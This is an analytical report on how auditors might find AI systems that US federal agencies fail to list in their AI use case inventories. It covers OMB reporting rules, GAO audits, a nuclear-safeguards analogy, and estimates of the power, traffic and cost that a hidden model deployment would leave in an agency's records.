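# Finding undeclared government AI deployments through compute, network and budget accounting

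## Government AI inventories and the auditors who check them

Each year, most US federal agencies must compile a list of the ways they use artificial intelligence, called an AI use case inventory, and publish most of it. Agencies write their own entries, and the military and intelligence services do not take part, so a government AI system can run without appearing on any public list. But a running system occupies specialised chips, draws electricity, moves data across networks and costs money, and somebody usually keeps records of these things. Whether auditors could use those records to find undeclared AI depends first on what the inventories contain and who checks them.

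### Models and the machines that run them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer processes many examples, such as text from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples well. During inference, a computer uses the finished model to turn an input, such as a question, a photograph or a benefits claim, into an answer, a label or a score. A "model run" is any period of training or inference.

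A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without telling the company that trained it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access over the internet. The hardware is usually the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs thousands of small calculations at once. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of GPUs and lasts weeks or months. Answering a request, called inference, takes far less computation. A small model can do it on a single GPU, though a busy service may keep many GPUs running around the clock. An agency can buy GPUs, rent them from a cloud company, or pay for a finished AI product and never deal with the hardware.

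### The duty to keep an inventory

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the requirement for agencies to inventory their AI uses to December 2020, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13960. The order required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI that were unclassified and not sensitive. Two years later, Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which also requires agencies to share their inventories with each other and make them public.

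The working rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Its memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept the inventory requirement. Agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, send them to OMB and post public versions. The memorandum also created a category of "high-impact" AI for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have a legal or other significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety, or access to housing, credit and public programmes. Agencies must complete an impact assessment before deploying a high-impact system.

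OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list an AI use whether it is in development, on trial, in operation or newly retired. The requirement covers both standalone AI and AI inside a larger system, whether agency staff or a contractor built it. An agency that is unsure whether to list a use should include it.

### What an entry contains

Each entry has up to 23 fields. The agency names the use, gives its stage of development, and describes the problem it should solve, the expected benefits and the system's output. Other fields cover the vendor, the data behind the model, and whether the system handles personal information. Deployed high-impact uses have nine further fields on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

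None of these fields records what hardware the system runs on, how much computing it uses or what it costs. This omission is the form's most important feature for finding undeclared AI by accounting, because the obvious method is to measure a total, such as a data centre's electricity use or a department's cloud bill, subtract everything the agency has declared, and seek an explanation for whatever remains. The inventory names the systems to subtract but gives no amounts for them. The best an auditor can do with the form alone is use the vendor's name and the name of the system that holds an Authorization to Operate (the formal security approval for a federal computer system) to find contracts and systems that have their own records.

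The vendor field is likely to matter often. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Washington think tank Brookings examined the roughly 1,600 entries in the 2025 inventories that give details of who developed the system, which most entries don't. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems in that group.

The descriptions are also thin, typically one sentence and rarely more than a paragraph, according to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Sanders and Schneier prefer the practice in Canada and France. Canada opened a register in 2025, and a longstanding directive there requires risk scoring and an impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires government bodies to tell people when a decision about them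 is automated and to let them appeal to a human reviewer. The French rule could help an auditor because a notice, if the agency sends it, is evidence of a system whether or not the system was listed.

Some uses need no individual entry. OMB lists 20 common uses of commercial software, including drafting documents, summarising reports, generating code and managing cybersecurity controls, that an agency can simply certify it has, unless a particular use is high-impact. The *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small trade agency, lists 11 such uses and no others. Nine of them rely on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the agency gave a user count of "1-100" for each.

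In a large department, the same certification can cover a great deal of computing. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three quarters of the government's largest agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A chatbot on that scale may well perform more inference than dozens of individually listed projects combined.

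### The 2025 count

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases, 445 of them high-impact. People who have written about it agree on those two numbers but disagree about how many agencies took part and how fast the total grew.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* says 56 agencies submitted inventories, while Brookings counted 41. The other 15 are probably agencies like the USITC, which submitted an inventory but contributed none of the 3,611 individual entries. Agencies that use no AI must also notify OMB, and some of the 15 may have done only that.

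Government Executive put the increase in AI use cases since 2024 at 105%, and Brookings put it at 69%. The 105% figure starts from the 1,757 use cases at 37 agencies that OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed on 17 December 2024, one day after the submission deadline. The Departments of Justice (240 use cases), Transportation (66) and Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16) submitted late. By 23 January 2025, their 376 use cases had brought the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) to 2,133 at 41 agencies. The 69% figure is better because the 105% figure compares a full year with an incomplete one.

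Even the 69% increase is a poor measure of how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected changed reporting requirements, chiefly the inclusion of research projects, and no major change in actual use. Excluding NASA from both years, growth was about 51%. The Department of Energy's list grew from 79 to 340 over the same period, and research uses have pushed that department's total up and down before. An auditor who treated the inventory as a stable baseline would mistake several hundred systems that were already running for new ones.

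The inventory also includes use cases that are not running systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases, about half, were deployed or on trial. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an anonymous tally of OMB's data file, lists 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired, which leaves the same 1,818. Roughly half the list should therefore correspond to no operational computing, although a system in development may still use GPUs for training or testing.

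Agencies also apply the high-impact label unevenly. They presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they were not, often reasoning that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings found that, within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used that reasoning to remove the label, while Customs and Border Protection kept it on systems whose output was not the sole basis for a decision. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times, and others did not. These inconsistencies seem to come from hundreds of offices interpreting the same instructions separately, and they don't suggest concealment. A system's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence of anything by itself.

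### The auditors

GAO and the inspectors general (IGs) are responsible for checking such claims from outside the offices that make them. GAO audits, evaluates and investigates for Congress, often at the request of particular members, and examines how agencies across the government spend public money and run their programmes. An IG audits and investigates the programmes, operations and contractors of a single agency, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. IGs have begun to look at AI. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's IG called in September 2026 for better classification of high-impact uses.

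GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) was the first broad check of the inventories. It covered the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies, leaving out the Department of Defense because GAO had recently reported on it separately. Twenty agencies listed a total of about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation, and three said they had none. Five of the 20 gave comprehensive information for every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some omitted required items such as the stage of development, and two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

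GAO recommended that the 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded by sending its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that it still had gaps. GAO's July 2025 review covered nine of the 15 agencies again, and the recommendations to all nine were still open then. These findings concern the early inventories, and OMB has since tightened the instructions and format. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* describes the process as generally improved with the 2024 edition.

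GAO's July 2025 review instead described how agencies use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a user's request. GAO selected 12 agencies and compared the 2023 and 2024 inventories of 11 of them, leaving out Defense, which was again exempt. Total uses rose from 571 to 1,110, and generative uses from 32 to 282. To identify the generative uses, the auditors read the names and summaries in the inventories and asked each agency to confirm the result. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer in time, so its figure is based only on GAO's reading. GAO again found duplicate entries and empty fields, but concluded that the data were reliable enough for a general overview.

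In both reviews, GAO compared the inventories with the instructions for filling them in, looked for errors and gaps, and interviewed officials. These checks can catch a blank field, a duplicate or a mislabelled entry. They can easily miss a system that nobody listed, because it leaves no such error in the inventory and an official who does not know about it cannot mention it in an interview. The 15 faulty inventories for fiscal year 2022 are therefore good evidence that agencies filled in the form badly, but almost no evidence of how many systems they left off it. I know of no reason to think the rate of errors is close to the rate of omissions.

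### What the rules leave out

The largest gaps in OMB's inventory are deliberate. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies submit nothing to it, and every other agency may leave out AI that is part of a National Security System, a legal category that covers computer systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported, in coverage that Brookings cites, that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The public learned of that use from the press, and no rule required the department to list it in the inventory.

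AI uses exempt from the public inventory may still appear on an internal list. GAO recommended in March 2022 that Defense improve its internal inventory process, and an auditor with the right clearance might work from the resulting inventory. Other readers now have slightly less information. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to submit metrics on AI uses that they did not have to list individually, but the 2025 guidance does not.

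Basic and applied research is exempt as well, but an agency must list a research project if its purpose is to develop an application for agency use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operation. Exempt projects may account for a larger share of an agency's computing than of its AI projects, since training a model for research can occupy far more hardware than running an office chatbot. A large block of GPU time with no matching inventory entry could therefore be lawful.

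Agencies also report some uses to OMB but withhold them from the public. OMB permits this where disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which governs public requests for federal records. If only some details are sensitive, the agency should remove those and publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

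The Justice Department uses this provision. Its *AI Inventory* page on the 2024 list of 241 entries says that the department withheld some information as sensitive for law enforcement, applied the FOIA standard, and leaned towards partial release. The 2025 list has 315 entries, including 50 from the FBI, which had 19 the year before. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that this list carries a similar notice. It is hard to judge from outside how much is withheld. The anonymous tally of OMB's file shows 24 entries across the government with details withheld, 15 of them at NASA and none at Justice. Given Justice's own notice, 24 is best read as a minimum.

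A use can therefore be missing from the published inventory but present in the version OMB holds, so an auditor who obtains the fuller version starts with fewer unexplained systems than a journalist does. According to Brookings, the 2025 figures also omit all AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body the Trump administration launched in early 2025, though none of OMB's listed exclusions obviously covers those deployments.

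## What counts as an undeclared deployment, and the case for finding it by accounting

An AI model run by or for a government body is an undeclared deployment if it appears in no inventory available to the auditor. Whether the DOGE systems missing from the 2025 inventories count as undeclared therefore depends partly on who is checking. A system listed only in OMB's fuller version is undeclared to a journalist, but not to an inspector general who has that version.

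The words "by or for" also need a boundary, because agencies often rely on other organisations' computers. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) gives a workable test, under which an agency uses another organisation's system if the agency's offices, employees or contractors log into that system or ask its owner to run a search for them. By this test, a federal officer who sends a photograph to a state agency for matching has used AI, even though no federal computer did the matching.

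### Why a system might be missing

The law exempts some AI systems from inventory requirements. An auditor who finds a large exempt system has shown that the method works, but hasn't found any wrongdoing. The people who run the system don't have to list it, so they have little reason to falsify its contracts or electricity bills, although they may classify those records.

Agencies leave out other systems by mistake. Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. It is hard to tell from outside why a system is missing. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, was in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not its 2024 one. Under OMB's 2025 rules, an agency that stops using a system must list it as retired for one more year, but may delete an entry that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. An entry that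 disappears without first being listed as retired could be newly exempt, withheld from the public or forgotten.

Staff may also use AI without their agency's knowledge. One US official described paying personally for Claude and doing in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In such cases the agency neither buys nor hosts the AI, and it has no record from which to write an inventory entry.

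Finally, officials can deliberately keep a system out of the inventory when they know it belongs there. They then have a motive to alter the records an auditor would rely on. None of the cases below is a proven example of this, but that is only weak evidence that concealment is rare, because successful concealment produces no public cases.

A meter or an invoice can show that a model ran, but auditors need interviews and documents to establish which of these explanations applies. An auditor who treats every unexplained server as a secret programme will probably spend a lot of time investigating exemptions and clerical errors.

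### The facial recognition survey

Federal law enforcement is a well-documented case of agencies not knowing what AI their own staff used. Facial recognition software converts a photograph into a mathematical representation and compares it with stored ones, so each search is a small inference run. Between April and November 2020, GAO surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers, and all 42 answered. Twenty said they owned a facial recognition system or used somebody else's. Fifteen had used systems belonging to states, localities or companies, and 14 of those 15 used facial recognition for criminal investigations.

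GAO asked the 14 agencies how they kept track of the outside systems their employees used. Thirteen had no complete, up-to-date information and no way to collect it. The exception, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, was still setting up its tracking. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said they did not track these systems because they did not own them, and the Postal Inspection Service considered tracking the owner's job.

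When GAO tested the questionnaire, some agencies warned that they could not guarantee their answers about other organisations' systems, because staff would sometimes have to work from memory. GAO therefore shortened the period covered by that question from five years to two. One agency first replied that its employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system.

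GAO checked the answers against contracting data, agency websites and privacy documents. But ten agencies had used commercial services on free trials, in some cases without signing a contract, so GAO could not have found every omission through contracting data. The Postal Inspection Service's trial with Vigilant Solutions lasted about ten months.

Clearview AI sells searches of billions of photographs gathered from the internet, and journalists had obtained internal company data on who used it. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*, that data included five agencies that told GAO they had not used Clearview. Among them were the Transportation Security Administration and the IRS's criminal investigators, each with 101 to 500 searches. An IRS spokesman had already acknowledged a small number of trial uses, and some of the five may not have counted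 trials as use. GAO replied that agencies had reported their own use and had been given several chances to correct it.

These searches took place before the government required an inventory, so no agency had broken a duty to declare them. They are still good evidence that an agency can be unable to declare a system, and that a vendor's log can record use its customer doesn't know about.

By March 2026, 11 of the 13 agencies had set up tracking, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. The other two, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration, were waiting for a Justice Department policy. Many of the new tracking systems depend on employees asking for approval or logging what they use. The Capitol Police, one of the five agencies in the Clearview data, said in 2024 that it no longer used outside systems and that its tracking had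 captured no such use. An empty log is consistent with that account, but the log would also be empty if officers had used outside systems without recording it.

### Hard cases

AI often arrives as a new feature in software that an agency already has. OMB's inventory rules cover such features, so one is undeclared if staff use it and the agency neither lists nor certifies it. The purchasing rules are narrower. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, so a feature can enter an agency without anyone treating it as an AI purchase. In GAO's survey, the Pentagon Force Protection Agency was running a system called BriefCam but said that its facial recognition component was not in operation, so GAO marked it "not in use". Turning that component on might not have required a new contract.

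An agency can also use a declared system for an undeclared purpose. OMB defines a use case by the "specific scenario" in which an agency uses AI, so a second purpose needs a second entry even if the software and hardware stay the same. If an agency lists a chatbot for drafting letters and staff begin using it to rank benefits claims, the ranking is undeclared. Accounting is a poor way to find it, since every chip and invoice belongs to a system on the list. Unless the ranking greatly increases the volume of computation, a whistleblower is more likely to reveal it.

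Replacing the model behind an existing entry, however, usually leaves the use declared. The inventory form has no field for the model's name or version. Scientific American quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, as saying that Claude sat "on top" of existing military software. A civilian agency with a similar arrangement could name the software company as its vendor and later change models without changing its entry. A larger model may need much more computation, so an auditor who expected the old level would find an excess even though the use was declared.

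The DOGE deployments count as undeclared if every inventory the auditor holds omits them. A DOGE team's involvement would not by itself excuse an agency from listing a tool. But Brookings does not name the tools, so it is impossible to tell whether the omissions are exemptions, errors or concealment.

Another problem is that a use can be forbidden without being undeclared, as the Defense Department's slow removal of Claude shows. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September. On 10 September, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael,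 told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, which implies that some had not. 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026) relays a BBC report in which unnamed sources said the military still used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. Officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had since stopped.

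The unfinished migration is a poor example of concealment because Michael discussed it openly, and the department was exempt from listing it in OMB's inventory anyway. Civilian agencies were under a separate order to cut ties with Anthropic, which a federal judge in California blocked on 27 August, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Defense Department's own exclusion of Claude, which was made under a different law. A civilian agency that used Claude in September and listed it in the inventory had declared it, whatever happened to the orders later. If the agency had marked Claude "retired" but kept using it, the continued use would have been undeclared.

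### The accounting argument

Accounting offers a way to look for such systems without relying on an agency's memory. If M is a measured total, such as the GPU-hours that a data centre delivered in a year, and D is the auditor's estimate of the part that declared activity used, the remainder is:

R = M − D

If R is large enough, something that is not on the list probably used the resource. The case for finding undeclared AI in this way has four premises:

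1. Every model run uses chips, energy, data movement or money.
2. Someone other than the operator records some of that use.
3. Auditors can cost declared activity closely enough for the remainder to show.
4. Someone with authority compares the two.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a matter of physics, but the use may fall outside what the auditor measures. A free trial of Clearview consumed the company's chips and electricity but cost the government nothing, and an official who pays for Claude at home adds nothing to the agency's bills. In both cases the remainder is zero. Auditors can partly address this by going to vendors as well as agencies, but a vendor may be unable to tell that a personal account belongs to a civil servant.

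The Clearview data show that premise 2 is true of some systems. It is much less certain for an agency that owns its hardware, because that agency keeps the logs of what each GPU did. The only outside record may be an electricity bill for a whole building, with cooling, lighting and ordinary servers on the same meter. A contractor's records are more detailed but less independent than they look, since the agency is the contractor's customer. An auditor also has to be able to get the outside records, and the public learned what was in Clearview's data from journalists rather than from an audit.

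I think premise 3 is the weakest, because both M and D have errors. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations σ_M and σ_D, the standard deviation of the remainder is:

σ_R = √(σ_M² + σ_D²)

Suppose a data centre's meters show 1,000,000 GPU-hours in a year, with an error of 1%, and declared projects should account for 950,000, with an error of 10%. The remainder is 50,000 GPU-hours, but its standard deviation is about 95,500, so the true figure could easily be zero. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of 5% would have to ignore any remainder below about 157,000 GPU-hours. A hidden workload would need to reach about 314,000 GPU-hours, or 36 GPUs running all year, for the auditor to have a 95% chance of catching it.

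Nearly all of the uncertainty in this example comes from the estimate of declared activity, so a better meter would barely help. The project staff know best how much computing a declared project used, but theirs are the claims the auditor is checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger check for use between rival states. Inspectors would use physically secure chips to test whether declared work is accurate, for instance by reproducing parts of it, and sensors such as power meters to test whether that work adds up to the expected total. The proposal still has unsolved technical problems and concerns thousands of chips running for months, so it gives little reason for confidence about detecting one server in a government office.

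The objection to premise 4 is that nobody may be making the comparison. GAO's reviews of the inventories never compared them with a measured total. During the facial recognition survey, GAO met companies that sell the technology and sent a draft of the report to Clearview, which gave technical comments. Yet GAO describes corroborating agencies' answers with contracts, websites and privacy documents, and doesn't mention usage data from any vendor. If GAO had asked for that data and Clearview had agreed to provide it, GAO might have found the same discrepancies as the journalists. This seems the easiest objection to overcome, because auditors or Congress could decide to require the comparison without any advance in measurement.

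### The nuclear precedent and its limits

Nuclear safeguards have relied on similar reasoning for decades. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states have not diverted material from civilian plants to weapons. A plant's operator declares how much plutonium or uranium it held at the start of a period and how much has since entered and left. At the end of the period, the operator measures what is physically there, and inspectors verify the result with measurements of their own. They call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

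MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

MUF is almost never exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore compare it with its expected error, as the auditor in the GPU example must. That error can be large even when the measurements are good. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. So inspectors supplement the annual balance with seals and cameras.

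Baker and colleagues divide the AI problem in a similar way. Inspectors would verify that declared computing was what the operator said it was, that the operator could account for all use of known data centres, and that nobody was hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An auditor who measures the remainder at one facility is doing the second task, and the accounts there could balance perfectly while an agency ran the undeclared system elsewhere.

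Computation also leaves no material for an inspector to measure afterwards. An inspector who measures a container of plutonium badly can measure it again, but a GPU that ran an undeclared model all winter looks much like one that sat idle. The nearest equivalent to a material balance is a balance of GPU-hours, which divides the available hours into idle time, declared work and everything else. An auditor can count the chips later to work out how many hours were available, but needs readings from the period to know how many were idle. If only the operator took those readings, the auditor has to trust them. A run may leave behind a file of weights or some output, but the operator can copy or delete either without changing any total in the balance.

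Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material is enough to matter, but a harmful use of AI can need very little computing. In a later review, GAO found that six agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches before they required staff to take training. Any one of those searches could have made an innocent person a suspect. Yet even at a minute of GPU time each, which is surely far too high, they would total 1,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of the meter's error in the example above.

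IAEA inspectors come from outside the country they inspect, while a US inspector general reports partly to the head of the agency under audit. IAEA inspectors also work under agreements written with possible cheating in mind, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. A US agency's refusal is weaker evidence, because the agency may have lawful reasons to withhold records, such as classification.

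In other ways the domestic auditor has an easier job. The power company, the cloud vendor and the Treasury all operate under the same country's laws as the agency, and none needs to admit a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues were also trying to catch states that are determined to hide violations. An agency that has merely forgotten to list a cluster of GPUs has probably not tried to disguise it, so a fairly crude estimate of the remainder could be enough to find it.

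## How much hardware, power, traffic and money a hidden model needs

That estimate can be cruder when the hidden system makes up a larger share of the total an auditor is checking. Hidden systems could range from a single server with eight GPUs, which can now run one of the strongest models that anyone can download, to a cluster for training a leading model, which needs more electricity than most government data centres can supply.

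### One server

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example. The company put the weights online on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The arithmetic depends on a model's size, so an American model as large would need similar hardware. This matters because an American agency might well avoid a Chinese model. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Homeland Security order that restricts another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in federal civilian procurement.

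The model has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only about 104 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word, averaging about three quarters of an English word), but any of them may be needed for the next one, so all of them have to be in GPU memory. They take up 1,561 GB, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs of 288 GB each, has 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB for the requests in progress.

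Older hardware does much worse. Eight B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory in total, which is 25 GB less than the model needs. With the even older H100, an agency would need 32 GPUs in four servers, and Spheron cites one such set-up that produced only 14 tokens per second for four users.

The official recommendations are higher. Moonshot AI suggests at least 64 accelerators for the previous version, K3, which is the same size. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up page for a widely used program that runs models, gives eight GPUs of a similar type as the minimum and advises several servers for production traffic. The larger figures are meant for a busy public service. An auditor who took 64 accelerators as the minimum would be looking for a deployment eight times larger than the smallest one that could run the model.

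Spheron measured 2,073 output tokens per second from K3.1 Pro on one B300 server handling 64 requests at once, about 32 tokens per second for each request. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of NVIDIA hardware, tested K3 on the same type of server and got 1,759 to 1,863 tokens per second with 64 requests, and about 100 with a single user. Both companies have a commercial interest in the hardware, but their results are reasonably close.

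The server can support more than 64 people, because people stop to read and type between requests. If C is the number of requests it handles at once, T the average pause and L the time it takes to answer, the number of active users is:

N = C × (1 + T / L)

Openzeka assumes that each user pauses for 45 seconds between receiving an answer and sending the next request. At 32 tokens per second, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 62 seconds, so N is 64 × (1 + 45/62), or about 110. An answer of 2,000 tokens is realistic because K3 always writes out some reasoning before it answers. Openzeka calculated 427 users for very short answers of 128 tokens, with a limit of 32 simultaneous requests to keep delays down. AI agents carry out many-step tasks without a person prompting each step, and they don't pause to read. The server could keep about 64 agents working continuously, or fewer if each has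 to hold long documents in memory.

NVIDIA gives the server's power consumption as 14.5 kW, and a data sheet from NVIDIA (2025) gives 15.1 kW for the version with built-in power supplies. Inference often draws less than the maximum, so 10 kW is a fair guess for the average.

Rental prices have risen quickly. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a retail price of $3.00 per GPU-hour alongside tests from August 2026. The firm's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, with tests up to late September, lists $4.25. At that price, renting an eight-GPU server for a year costs 8 × 8,760 × $4.25, or about $298,000. Spheron's price on 12 November was $53.92 an hour for the whole server, or about $472,000 over a year. But that was a spot price, which can double in an afternoon, and the owner can take the server back without notice.

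The purchase price is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of ownership for the largest cloud companies at $2.26 per GPU-hour, or about $630,000 per server over four years. If that includes electricity and hosting as well as hardware, the server itself probably costs around half a million dollars. An agency buying only one would pay more than a cloud company.

### One server against the totals

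In a data centre that draws 5 MW, a 10 kW server accounts for 0.2% of the load, and 14.5 kW is 0.29%. American utilities commonly bill large customers using meters of accuracy class 0.2 or 0.5, whose readings are within 0.2% or 0.5% of the true value under normal conditions. At 5 MW, those limits are 10 kW and 25 kW, so the server's draw is about as large as the error that the meter's class permits.

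Meter error is a smaller obstacle to finding a hidden model than the normal variation in a data centre's load. The error tends to be steady, so a new 10 kW load would raise the reading by about 10 kW even if the reading was already slightly wrong. But the data centre's total load can easily change by hundreds of kilowatts as jobs start and stop and the cooling responds to the weather, and the auditor has to explain those changes before attributing a 10 kW rise to a hidden model.

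To be detected at the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection as in the earlier GPU-hours example, a hidden load has to be at least 3.29 times the standard deviation of the remainder. Suppose declared work accounts for nearly all of the 5 MW and the auditor's estimate of it has an error of 10%, or 500 kW. The smallest load the auditor can reliably detect is then about 1,645 kW, or 113 servers at full power. If the error in the estimate falls to 1%, the smallest detectable load falls to about 12 servers. Even with a perfect estimate, the meter's error would remain, and if it were 10 kW, one or two servers could still go undetected.

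A hidden server can still be hard to detect in a smaller data centre. In the GPU-hours example, one server running all year would provide 70,080 GPU-hours, or 7% of the total. That is less than half the alarm threshold, and the auditor would catch it only about 18% of the time.

Text uses very little of a network's capacity. At 2,073 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, the server outputs roughly 0.7 GB a day. One person can use as much in an hour of high-definition video calls. If an agency has 10,000 employees who each move 1 GB a day, the total is 10 TB, and the model's output is 0.007% of it. The formatting that software adds to each token could multiply the size of the output, but even a fiftyfold increase would raise its share to only about 0.4%.

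The weights are far easier to notice. They total 1,561 GB, which is 16% of that agency's daily traffic and about as much data as the model outputs in six years. If the weights crossed the agency's network, the best chance of noticing the model through traffic volume was on the day they arrived.

The results for money are similar. A $298,000 rental is 0.03% of a $1 billion IT budget, a realistic size for a large department, and about 0.0003% of federal IT spending, which exceeds $100 billion a year. It would be 3% of a small agency's $10 million IT budget, and somebody in the finance office would probably ask about it.

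### Larger deployments and training

Supermicro builds servers with the same GPUs and fits up to 18 servers in a rack. It describes a full-scale cluster as eight of these racks, or 1,152 GPUs. Four such clusters would have 4,608 GPUs in 576 servers and could serve about 63,000 active users on the assumptions above. The table compares that deployment with the single server and with a 90-day training run on 100,000 GPUs. xAI built a cluster of about that size in 2024, so 100,000 GPUs is a conservative number for a leading model today. The power figures are based on 14.5 kW per server, and the costs are based on $4.25 per GPU-hour.

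| | One server | 576 servers | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 4,608 | 100,000 |
| Maximum power | 14.5 kW | 8.4 MW | 181 MW |
| Compared with a 5 MW data centre | 0.29% | 1.7 times | 36 times |
| Rental cost | $298,000 a year | $172 million a year | $918 million for 90 days |
| Share of a $1 billion IT budget | 0.03% | 17% | 92% |
| Share of $100 billion in federal IT spending | 0.0003% | 0.17% | 0.9% |

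The larger deployment would not fit in the 5 MW data centre. Wherever it ran, an auditor with the electricity bill would almost certainly notice it. It would also take up 17% of a department's IT budget, which would be hard to explain away, but its text output would still be only about 4% of the 10 TB of daily traffic. It would still be too small to show up in the federal total, so an auditor working from spending would have to look at individual departments or accounts.

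Training a strong model that is somewhat behind the leaders takes much less, and here power and money give different answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, and its developer trained it on 32 trillion tokens, according to the cloud company Lambda. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

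NVIDIA rates the eight-GPU server at 72 quadrillion operations per second for training, or 9 quadrillion per GPU. If each GPU sustains a sixth of that rate, the run takes about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about nine weeks on one 1,152-GPU cluster. The cluster would draw up to 2.1 MW, or 42% of the data centre's 5 MW. Renting it for the run would cost about $7.4 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion IT budget. An auditor would probably notice such a run from the power readings, but probably not from the department's total spending alone. The real cost would be higher because the estimate leaves out failed attempts and later stages of training.

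### Where to measure

A facility's total electricity use is enough to reveal a frontier training run or a deployment of several hundred servers, if the auditor is looking at the right facility. Whether it reveals a deployment of roughly a dozen to a hundred servers depends on how well the auditor can predict the declared load. To detect smaller deployments, the auditor needs readings from individual racks or servers.

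Rack readings help most where GPU servers are rare. Many older server rooms have racks that draw 5 to 10 kW, so adding a B300 server would at least double a rack's load. In one of Supermicro's dense racks, it would be one of 18 similar machines and account for 5.6% of the load. If the auditor can predict each of the other 17 machines' draw to within 10%, and the errors are independent, the combined error is about 6 kW and the auditor has a good chance of detecting the extra server. But if all 17 are busier than expected in the same week, the error could reach 25 kW and hide it.

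A reading from each server shows whether an unlisted machine is drawing power. The reading is much less conclusive when the hidden model shares a server with declared work, because the auditor then needs to know how much extra computation could go undetected in it. This quantity is called the hidden-compute bound.

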